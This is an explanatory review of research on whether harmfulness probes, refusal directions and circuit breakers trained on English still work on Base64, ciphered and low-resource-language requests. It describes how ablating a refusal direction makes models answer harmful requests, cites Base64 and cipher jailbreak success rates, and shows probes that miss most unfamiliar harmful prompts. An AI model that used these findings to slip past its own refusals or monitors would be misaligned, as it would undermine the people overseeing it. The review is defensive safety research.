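# Do harmfulness probes, refusal directions and circuit breakers built from plain English work on encoded and non-English requests?

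## How the three safeguards use a model's internal activations

Representation-level safeguards protect a language model by reading or changing the numbers it computes internally, whereas an ordinary content filter inspects the text going in or coming out. The best-studied safeguards of this kind are harmfulness probes, refusal directions and circuit breakers. A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses these internal numbers to flag harmful requests. A refusal direction is a pattern in the same numbers that controls whether the model declines a request. A circuit breaker is extra training that makes a harmful answer break down while the model is producing it. Researchers mostly build these safeguards from plain English examples. But language models also answer requests in dozens of other languages, and some can follow text in Base64 or a simple cipher, so a harmful request may arrive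 in a form that the examples didn't include.

The question matters in practice because companies use these tools. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their experiments shaped the probes Google put into user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the public evidence on languages and encodings comes from models of roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters that anyone can download and inspect. It is uncertain how far that evidence applies to the strongest models of late 2026.

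### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much later work uses. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and whatever the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

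An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. It may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a request of 50 tokens produces 1,600 activations.

In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron transforms each token's vector separately. Because of attention, the activation at the end of a request can contain a summary of everything before it. Safeguards often work on that activation, since the harm in a request usually depends on how its words combine rather than on any single word.

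They also treat a vector as a point in space. A vector of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where the same geometry holds. If harmful requests tend to lie further along some direction in that space than harmless ones, a single number, the position along that direction, can be used to tell them apart. Researchers have often found such a direction, mostly with English text, but the design of language models doesn't guarantee that one exists, and the finding might not hold for other kinds of text.

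### Harmfulness probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as an instrument for studying what each layer of a neural network makes available to the next. As a safeguard, it comes down to a weighted sum:

score = w·x + b

Here x is an activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w·x multiplies each number in x by its matching weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the harmful examples in a labelled collection score high and the harmless ones low. Kramár and colleagues describe a linear probe that averages w·x over all the tokens of a prompt, using activations from a middle layer of the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead scores each token separately, with a score above zero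 indicating harm.

Probes are attractive because they require little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer, so a probe adds only the weighted sum. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best ones, somewhat more elaborate than a linear probe, performed about as well as asking a language model to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, a weakness unrelated to the prompts' language.

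The safeguard triggers when the score is above a chosen threshold. It may then block the request or send it to a slower, more careful classifier. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted mix of false alarms and misses on a validation set, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. So a probe built from English has both its weights and its threshold fitted to English, and either can fail on other input while the other still works.

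A developer can set w without training by taking the average activation on one class of text and subtracting the average on the other. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues did this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) to detect breaches of written regulations. Ten labelled pairs of texts were enough to set the direction, and scoring a new text took one dot product. The same subtraction produces the refusal direction.

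### The refusal direction

The refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave chat models 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, recorded the activations at a given layer and token position, averaged each group and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

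Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, leaving only how the harmful prompts differ on average. That includes any accidental difference in tone or vocabulary as well as the harm.

Each combination of layer and token position gives its own r, so the researchers had to choose one. They looked only at positions after the user's instruction, where the chat format inserts a few fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. These tokens are identical in every prompt, so any difference between their activations must come from the text before them. The researchers tested each candidate on a small set of held-out prompts and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals the most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it barely changed the model's output on harmless requests. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a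 direction found so close to the output might only control the opening words of a refusal, such as "I", rather than the decision to refuse.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used much the same procedure in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They measured the strength of refusal as the logarithm of the probability that the answer opens with a typical refusal token, such as "Sorry", minus the logarithm of the probability that it opens with anything else. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction they selected was at around layer 12 of 32.

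With r scaled to length 1, two operations use it. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r, multiplying r by that number gives the corresponding piece of x, and the subtraction takes it away. Everything at right angles to r stays as it was. Addition pushes the other way:

x′ = x + αr

where α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and every token, which prevents a later layer from writing the direction back into the residual stream. Addition needed only one layer. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablation led models to answer harmful requests that they had refused before, and addition led them to refuse harmless ones. The researchers cautioned that the result might not hold for larger proprietary models.

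In these models, a harmful request ordinarily appears to trigger refusal by moving the activations along the refusal direction r, so r counts as a safeguard even though anyone with the weights can delete it. A developer can also add r to make refusal more likely, or use r·x as a detector's score. If a request in a cipher does not move the activations along r, all of these uses may fail.

Given later research, the single direction is probably best understood as an effective way to control refusal rather than a full explanation of it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is unclear, and found a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and needless refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages,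 reviews two other findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and a separate one for refusal, at the markers that follow. They could change one without the other, and some attacks suppressed the refusal while the internal sign of harm remained. In such cases, a harmfulness probe could flag a request that the model goes on to answer.

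### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, changed the model itself. They fine-tuned it to push its activations away from their original values on harmful text and to keep them where they were on ordinary conversations. Afterwards, when the model starts on a harmful answer, its activations shift to values that are useless for continuing it, and the text degenerates or stops. This requires no separate detector or threshold. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues found it practical to remove the users' requests from the harmful text and keep only the answers, so that training would affect the activations behind harmful writing and not those behind refusal. They argue that this focus on answers makes the method robust, because an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways but a model that complies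 must still produce the harmful content, and they hold that the activations for producing it do not depend on how the request was phrased. Their argument does not settle whether those activations also stay the same when the answer itself is in Yoruba or in a cipher.

### Ciphers, Base64 and low-resource languages

An encoded request is a request rewritten by a fixed rule, which anyone who knows the rule can reverse. A letter-substitution cipher swaps each letter for another according to a table. Base64, a standard common in email attachments, writes computer data with 64 printable characters and turns the word "cat" into "Y2F0". Encoded text breaks into unfamiliar tokens, usually many more than the original text would, and a language model has to recover the meaning somewhere in its layers before any safeguard could respond to that meaning. Only some models can do this. A model that cannot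 decode a request cannot answer it usefully either, so the dangerous cases are those where the model understands the request but the safeguard does not trigger.

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. The usual example in this research is Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in and around Nigeria. Unlike a cipher, Yoruba is a natural language, and models have been trained on some text in it, but they may lack safety training in it. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned for a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in that language. English meets this standard, but Yoruba does not.

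### Ranking, triggering and changing behaviour

Papers on these safeguards often report that one "transfers" to a new language or encoding. The word can mean that harmful inputs in the new form still score higher than harmless inputs in the same form. It can also mean that the harmful inputs still cross the original threshold, or that ablating or adding a direction found in English changes how the model responds to inputs in the new form. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

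The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector reaches 100%, guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means that the detector tends to rank harmless inputs above harmful ones. AUROC doesn't use a threshold. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that, as a result, any change that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC the same. For example, halving every score doesn't change AUROC, but a detector with a fixed threshold may stop working.

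How often a detector flags harmless and harmful inputs depends on its threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags. Developers commonly choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 1%, and then set the threshold so that 1% of a sample of harmless prompts score above it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of jailbreak attempts, compares this target with the detector's actual false-positive rate on a different harmless sample, which may differ from the target.

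The compliance rate measures changes in behaviour. It is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues gave their models 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the non-English prompts and responses back into English, and used the WildGuard classifier to decide whether the model had complied. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the English prompts and 82.9% of the Yoruba ones. The rate counts every answer that is not a refusal, however poor, so it measures how often a model tries to answer more than how dangerous its answers are.

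An example with invented numbers shows how a score can rank requests correctly without triggering on the right ones. Suppose an activation x has only two numbers, the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the score is r·x. A developer who has seen only English requests sets the threshold at 4.2, halfway between the scores of two English requests.

| Input | Activation x | Score r·x | Above 4.2? |
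|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 5) | 0.6×5 + 0.8×5 = 7.0 | yes |
| English, harmless | (1, 1) | 0.6×1 + 0.8×1 = 1.4 | no |
| Encoded, harmful | (2, 2) | 0.6×2 + 0.8×2 = 2.8 | no |
| Encoded, harmless | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6×0.5 + 0.8×0.5 = 0.7 | no |

The harmful encoded input scores four times as high as the harmless one, so the ranking is perfect and AUROC is 100%. But the safeguard triggers on neither, because separation, the distance between the harmful and harmless scores, has shrunk from 5.6 to 2.1 and both scores now fall below the old threshold. Reporting only AUROC would make the safeguard look successful even though every encoded attack would get through.

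Changing the threshold to 2.1 would sort all four inputs correctly. Real traffic includes millions of harmless prompts whose scores vary, so a threshold low enough to catch the weak signals from encoded harmful requests will also flag some harmless English prompts. How many it flags depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap, which AUROC on the encoded inputs alone does not measure.

The gap between ranking and triggering also appears in real detectors. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both probe and threshold fixed while they replaced the underlying model with a newer version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC did not move by more than 0.58 percentage points in any of the 18. In most of the comparisons where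 the threshold failed, scores had drifted upward and the probe flagged too much; in one it flagged too little. Their experiment changes the model and holds the prompts constant, whereas a Base64 request changes the prompt and leaves the model alone, but a shift in scores affects a fixed threshold the same way in both cases. Shire and Kim restored the intended false-positive rate by re-scoring stored harmless prompts and moving the threshold, with no new labels. This remedy partly applies to changed prompts too, but for a new language the developer would need harmless prompts in that language and would have to know that it was coming.

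Changing the inputs has caused similar problems. When Sadhu and colleagues applied a direction to kinds of text that were not used to find it, it kept some of its ability to rank texts, with an average AUROC of 73% against 56% for random directions. But a threshold carried over from other domains produced false-positive rates of 77 to 94%. Luo and colleagues used a score computed from attention patterns in Llama 3.1 8B, a method closely related to an activation probe. On an English collection of jailbreak prompts, its AUROC was still 85%, but a threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts caught only 3% of the harmful ones. A threshold fitted to the collection itself would have caught 25%.

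Interventions behave differently from detectors. Ablation has no threshold and removes whatever lies along r, however large or small. The harmful English activation in the example, (5, 5), has a score of 7, so ablation removes 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. From the harmful encoded activation, (2, 2), it removes a smaller piece, (1.68, 2.24), and leaves (0.32, −0.24), which also has a score of 0. So Wang and colleagues' finding that ablating a direction from English raised compliance in other languages is good evidence that those languages share the direction, but it doesn't show whether a detector with an English threshold would ever trigger on them. Addition also acts the same way on every input, raising each score by exactly α. An α of 1.4 would lift the harmful encoded request to the threshold, and an α of 2.8 would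 lift the harmless English one there as well.

A good detector score also doesn't imply anything about what the model will do. Luo and colleagues wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreak templates and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 27 of them harmfully. They found that a filter with a threshold targeting a 5% false-positive rate would have blocked 42.5% of the failed attempts but only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

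## Three views on whether the safeguards should transfer

Existing research on language models gives some reason to expect a safeguard built from plain English to work on Yoruba or Base64, and some reason to expect it to fail. One view is that safeguards should transfer broadly, because models turn different languages into much the same internal representation. Another is that they should transfer narrowly, because safety training and probe data cover only a small part of what a model can read. A third is that a safeguard works if the model has extracted the input's meaning by the point where the safeguard acts.

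Few researchers hold just one of these views. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) draw on all three in *OMNIGUARD*, a paper about detecting harmful prompts. They build their classifier on representations shared across languages, say that attacks in rare languages and ciphers work because safety training is narrow, and concede that the classifier may miss harm when the underlying model doesn't understand the input. The views are still worth separating because they lead to different remedies and different ideas of which inputs are dangerous.

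### Broad transfer: languages share a representation

A request in German and its English translation have few tokens in common, but they should get the same answer. A model could handle both efficiently by converting them into a common form, working on that, and converting the result into the language of the reply in its last layers. Safeguards often act on the middle layers, where the common form should be. If that form represents whether a request is harmful, a probe or refusal direction found in English should work in any language the model can convert into it.

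The best-known evidence for a common form comes from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They studied Llama 2, an open family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and training text that was about 90% English. They mainly used the logit lens, which takes the model's last step, converting an activation into next-token probabilities, and applies it to earlier layers. This gives a rough idea of which word the model favours at each layer. The prompts had obvious one-word answers, such as the Chinese for the French "fleur". In the 80-layer model, the logit lens showed no sensible word in the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English version of the answer was the most probable, although neither the word to translate nor the correct answer was English. The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last ten layers.

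Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers hold concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. They didn't go as far as concluding that the model translates its input into English, processes it in English and translates the result back. Only a small part of each middle-layer activation pointed towards output words in any language, so much of the rest could hold information that the logit lens can't show. On either account, English examples look like a good starting point for building a safeguard, at least in a model trained mostly on English.

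Models may rely on English less than this suggests. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites a finding by Schut and colleagues that Aya-23, which has more balanced training data, used English internally about 50% of the time, against about 70% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same activations in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and got conflicting answers. English looked prominent through the logit lens, but much less so when they compared each activation with typical activations for each language. That comparison is more relevant to safeguards, because a probe also depends on where an activation lies and not on which word it would decode to. By this measure, languages mixed in some layers of Llama 2, Aya-23 and Apertus, but stayed in separate regions in almost all layers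 of OLMo 2.

Separate regions needn't prevent transfer if meaning and language vary independently. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this by copying activations from one prompt into another. The source prompt might ask for the Italian word for "book" and the target prompt for the Chinese word for "lemon". In Llama 2 7B, the model still produced "lemon" in Chinese when activations were copied at layers 0 to 11. At layers 12 to 16 it produced "lemon" in Italian, and in later layers "book" in Italian. So the language could change while the concept stayed the same. They then averaged the activations for one concept over several languages and inserted the average. This improved the model's translations, whereas it should have garbled them if concept and language were inseparable. The result held in six other models of 2 to 70 billion parameters.

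Dumas and colleagues give an example of what full independence could look like. Suppose that an activation is a sum, x = c + l, where c carries the concept, l carries the language, and the two lie in dimensions at right angles to each other. A linear probe's score is then:

w·x + b = w·c + w·l + b

If all the training examples are in English, l is the same in each of them, and training can't separate w·l from the constant b. In another language l changes, and every score shifts by the same amount. Harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, but scores may fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The refusal direction r is safer because subtracting one English average from the other cancels l, so r contains only differences in meaning and r·x doesn't depend on the language. Real activations won't divide this neatly. But even in the ideal case, shared meaning is a stronger guarantee that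 harmful requests will rank above harmless ones than that they will trigger the safeguard.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds evidence from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages, and the same features (patterns of activity that researchers can match to a concept) for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The full study, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found the most sharing in the middle layers. It also found that the improvement over the smaller model was especially large for pairs that have no alphabet in common, such as English and Chinese.

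That study also suggests how refusal could come to cover many languages. During pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, the model appears to learn many separate concepts of harm. Fine-tuning then seems to connect them to general features for harmful requests, which produce a refusal. If the model already uses the same concepts across many languages, connecting them in English connects them for the other languages too. This hypothesis fits the studies Dumas and colleagues cite in which safety training in English alone carried over to other languages. Wang and colleagues add that people refuse requests in every language, so models may plausibly represent refusal in a language-independent way.

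The argument is weaker for ciphers than for natural languages. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models place inputs with similar meanings close together, even when one is text and the other is an image or a sound. On that reasoning, a model would also place Base64 text close to the English it encodes. But when Verma and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B's activations on English sentences with its activations on the same sentences in other languages and in ciphers, the match was much weaker for the ciphers.

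Even between natural languages, representations are only partly shared, and how much depends on training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found almost no sharing between English and Mandarin in GPT-2, an older and mostly English model, and more in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared 40 models of 310 million parameters that differed only in their training languages. Adding a language changed how English concepts were arranged relative to one another, on average most in the middle layers. These models are far smaller than any that companies deploy, but the result is a reason not to assume that the middle layers are language-neutral.

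### Narrow transfer: safety data covers less than pretraining

The argument for narrow transfer is that safety training uses far less data than pretraining, and less varied data. Pretraining text is so large and varied that models pick up abilities nobody planned for, including some ability to read encoded text. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term mismatched generalization for the result, in which a model can understand some kinds of input but hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests written in them. Its clearest example is Base64, which large models probably learn to read during pretraining but which safety training is unlikely to include.

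They tested the idea in 2023 on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests in plain English, and Claude answered none. In the most effective Base64 condition, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%.

Those models are long out of date, so the figures are not a guide to current systems. Even at the time, they were far from showing that safety training fails completely on encoded text. GPT-4 refused 66% of the Base64 requests and Claude refused 56%. Either refusal carried over further than you would expect from the hypothesis, or the safety data included some encoded text. Wei and colleagues couldn't check because the companies hadn't released the models or their training data.

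Their more lasting argument was that progress could widen the gap. Each new ability lets a model handle inputs that the safety data may not cover, so a stronger model needs safeguards for more kinds of input. They concluded that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, which they called safety-capability parity. For instance, a filter has to be able to decode Base64 to flag a harmful request written in it.

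A harmfulness probe seems to meet this demand, since it benefits from any decoding the model has done. But it is trained on labelled examples that may be even narrower in range than the safety data. If the examples are few and in English, a direction that tracks alarming words might separate harmful from harmless requests as well as one that tracks harm. A cipher removes those words, so on this view a probe can fail on a request that the model understands perfectly.

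*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still treats mismatched generalization as one of the main ways safety training fails, and Verma and colleagues apply the idea to attacks through images and audio. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) improves on the original hypothesis by considering which domains of language a model's training covered. The original doesn't specify how far safety training should generalize, so it can explain almost any failure afterwards but predicts few in advance.

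### Transfer follows comprehension

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results in the same experiment suggest a different explanation. It answered only 3% of the Base64 requests, but it wasn't any safer than the larger models. Wei and colleagues labelled 91% of its replies unclear, meaning that it hadn't understood the request or had wandered off the topic. A letter-substitution cipher had a similar effect on the stronger models, making 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's unclear.

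If the model can't work out what an input means, its activations contain no sign of harm for a probe to detect. But the model can't give a useful answer either, so a low detection rate on ciphers it can't read is not a concern. Averaging that rate with results on readable ciphers makes a safeguard look worse than it is. When the model can read an input, a safeguard should work about as well as the model understands that input.

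Models understand some languages much better than others. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, followed EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, through 26 stages of its pretraining. They used the copying technique of Dumas and colleagues on 256 pairs of nouns. A shared representation of concepts appeared early, but how well a language connected to it depended on that language's share of the training data. Spanish and French made up around 6% of the data each, and Estonian and Finnish around 1%. Swahili and Welsh were absent, and the model largely failed to translate words into or out of them. It did fairly well with Cantonese, which was also absent but resembles Mandarin. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) cites a related finding that models do better at tasks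 such as reading comprehension in languages whose representations match those of English more closely. If the comprehension view is right, safeguards should be weaker in languages that the model understands less well.

The meaning also has to appear early enough for the safeguard to use it. A probe at layer 12 cannot detect what the model works out only at layer 20, and a probe applied at the end of the request cannot detect what emerges during the answer. The Transformer Circuits Thread study traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a word puzzle concealed the dangerous subject of a request. The model spelled out the hidden word piece by piece without first representing what it meant. The features for a harmful request became strongly active only after the model had begun to restate the request in its answer, and it gave some information before it stopped and refused. This was a single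 prompt, but it shows that a model can act on a hidden message before its refusal mechanisms have anything to respond to.

The weak point of the comprehension view is its assumption that harmful requests become easier to detect as they become more dangerous. A model that only partly understands a Yoruba request might still give a useful answer while its activations show only a faint sign of harm, so the safeguard could miss the request. Testing the view also requires a measure of comprehension that doesn't depend on the safeguard. Otherwise researchers could attribute any missed request to the model's failure to understand it.

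### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what to expect from a safeguard built from plain English if each view is right. Nobody has committed to every entry. A safeguard "works" if it triggers on harmful requests, or stops the harmful answer, without stopping too many harmless requests.

| Input | Broad transfer | Narrow transfer | Transfer follows comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language the model knows well, with little safety data | Works | Often fails | Works |
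| Language the model knows poorly | Works, perhaps less well | Fails | Weakens along with comprehension |
| Cipher the model can't read | No shared meaning to detect | Fails | Fails, with little danger |
| Cipher the model reads fluently, with no safety data | Works | Fails | Works |
| Cipher the model decodes only while answering | No clear prediction | Fails | Fails on the request, may work during the answer |

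The most informative case is a cipher that the model reads fluently but that resembles nothing in its safety training or the probe's examples, because narrow transfer and transfer by comprehension lead to opposite predictions there. The views also differ on how safeguards built from English will fare in future models. These safeguards should improve without extra work if models share more of their representations as they grow, as Haiku did compared with a smaller model, but should fall further behind if abilities grow faster than safety data, as Wei and colleagues feared.

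The disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can address:

- Do harmfulness probes respond to meaning or to wording? A probe that depends on English vocabulary could do very well on English tests and have nothing to work with in a cipher, even one that the model reads easily.
- When refusal fails in a language that the model knows poorly, is the direction wrong or is the separation too small? A wrong direction would call for new examples in that language, whereas weak separation would leave the English direction usable but the signal along it faint.
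- Is training on plain text enough once the model understands a cipher? If it is, developers don't need to collect harmful examples in every encoding that a model might learn.
- Does the meaning appear early enough, both in the layers and in the text, for the safeguard to act on it? A developer could sometimes fix a failure of timing by moving the safeguard to a later layer or by checking the answer as well as the request.
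- Do circuit breakers, which act on the answer and not on the request, share these limits?

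## Do harmfulness probes read meaning or surface wording?

Harmfulness probes usually score close to 100% on tests in plain English. But the harmful and harmless prompts in the standard collections differ in many ways besides harm, and a probe can score well by picking up any of these differences. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests widely used in this research, and found that openly alarming words were unusually common and many of the prompts were near-duplicates.

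### Results on unfamiliar English datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. (This is not the Wang team that studied refusal directions across languages.) Each probe used the last-layer activation at the prompt's last token. The training data was at most 500 prompts from one harmful collection and at most 500 from one harmless collection. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections.

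The probes missed most harmful prompts from collections they weren't trained on. Their harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and their harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They correctly classified 79 to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another harmless collection, but caught at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, and in the worst cases almost none. Larger models didn't help. When the harmful training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 15.2% of AdvBench and the one on Llama 3.1 70B caught 0.4%.

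Random guessing would have caught about half of AdvBench, so these probes had learned something that made them classify it as harmless. They may have learned to tell questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that relied on this difference could do well in training, and it would then group AdvBench with Alpaca. This is only a guess, but it fits the later experiments in the same paper.

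Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used much broader training data, with 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Of these prompts, 47% were malicious, meaning harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, or prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email, document or tool output that an AI agent reads). A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 99.6% in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the collections and holds back a random fifth of the prompts for testing. Fomin then held out each collection in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one held out.

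| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 99.8% | 82.9% |

These probes still ranked unfamiliar attacks far better than chance, but the share they caught at a fixed threshold was much less predictable. When the collection being tested was left out of training, the Llama 3.1 8B probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. For six collections with official test sets, leaving the collection out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 percentage points. One of the 18 collections contains jailbreaks in several languages, and the probe caught 55.8% of them. This low rate is hard to attribute to the languages, because the probe did worse on HarmBench, which is in English.

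Part of the problem may be how researchers assemble such benchmarks. Most of Fomin's collections were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could usually label a prompt correctly by recognising which collection it came from. A separate classifier identified the right collection from the same activations 89.1% of the time. But single-label collections can't be the main cause, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five collections that contained both kinds of prompt.

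Fomin tried to remove information about a prompt's source by deleting the 16 directions that best identified it. Accuracy on missing collections fell by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so these directions seem to carry some of the information about harm too. Six other remedies, including reweighting the collections and training the classifier to ignore the source, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points. Deleting 14 individual features that looked like shortcuts barely changed AUROC, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

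### What control tasks and held-out categories can rule out

Researchers who used probes to study grammar met a version of this problem earlier. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced a check in which each word gets a random label and a probe has to learn it. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. The difference between the two results is called selectivity:

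selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If selectivity is low, a probe's high accuracy may reflect its capacity to memorise more than information in the activations. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity, while more complex probes tend to have low selectivity.

The simplest equivalent control for a harmfulness probe is to shuffle the harmful and harmless labels among the prompts and train again. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, which can usually fit any labelling of a thousand prompts, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is not evidence that the probe detects harmfulness. On new prompts, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) explains this for a similar control on image-generating models. If the probe does better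 than chance, information about the test labels has probably leaked into training.

But shuffling also breaks the link between labels and wording. Suppose "bomb" appears in 30% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and the two groups are the same size. After shuffling, it appears in about 15% of each group and no longer predicts the label. A detector that only looks for "bomb" will fall to chance on the shuffled labels and pass the control. So control tasks can rule out memorisation, but they can't show whether a probe reads meaning or wording.

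*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of probes on video models, points out that some controls score at chance by construction, and that it is more informative to compare a probe with baselines that could carry a real signal. For harmfulness, an obvious baseline is a classifier that uses only the words. Wang and colleagues built one that counts single words and short phrases. Its accuracy was between 84 and 100%, mostly above 95%, when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Their probes on the first layer of three models, where a model has barely begun to combine words, reached 94 to 98%. Both results show that the tests are easy to pass without understanding the prompts, though they don't show that probes on later layers pass them in the same way.

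Holding out a whole category of data is a stricter test than shuffling labels. Fomin removed every collection of direct harmful requests from training and trained the probe on jailbreaks, prompt injections and the other categories. The probe then caught 44.6% of the direct requests, compared with 71.1% when only one such collection was held out at a time. A good result would have ruled out vocabulary and formatting peculiar to direct requests as the explanation, but not cues common to every category, such as the usual English ways of asking for instructions.

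A poor result is harder to interpret, because a probe trained on hidden commands and password theft may have learned a reasonable category of attacks that doesn't include plain questions about weapons. By contrast, scores on jailbreaks and prompt injections fell by only about one point each when Fomin removed their whole category.

The held-out category also helps to explain a large difference between the two papers' results. On Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15 to 42% of AdvBench after training on two collections, while Fomin's caught 90.8% after training on all the other collections in that paper. The classifiers differed too, but the most obvious difference is the amount and variety of training data. However, Fomin's training data included HarmBench, the other collection of direct requests, whose activations resemble those of AdvBench. Much of the improvement may therefore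 have come from including HarmBench rather than from the variety of the training data.

Holding out a style or format has a similar weakness if all the prompts come from one source. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations of one tone, length, format or language (English, French, German or Hindi) and tested them on others. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. This is encouraging, but any quirk of the process that generated the conversations would appear in both the training and test data. The probes were also trained to detect high stakes, which is a different property from harm.

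### Keeping the wording and changing the harm

To test whether probes respond to meaning or wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responds to harm should not flag the new prompts. Across three models and four collections of harmful prompts, the probes flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions.

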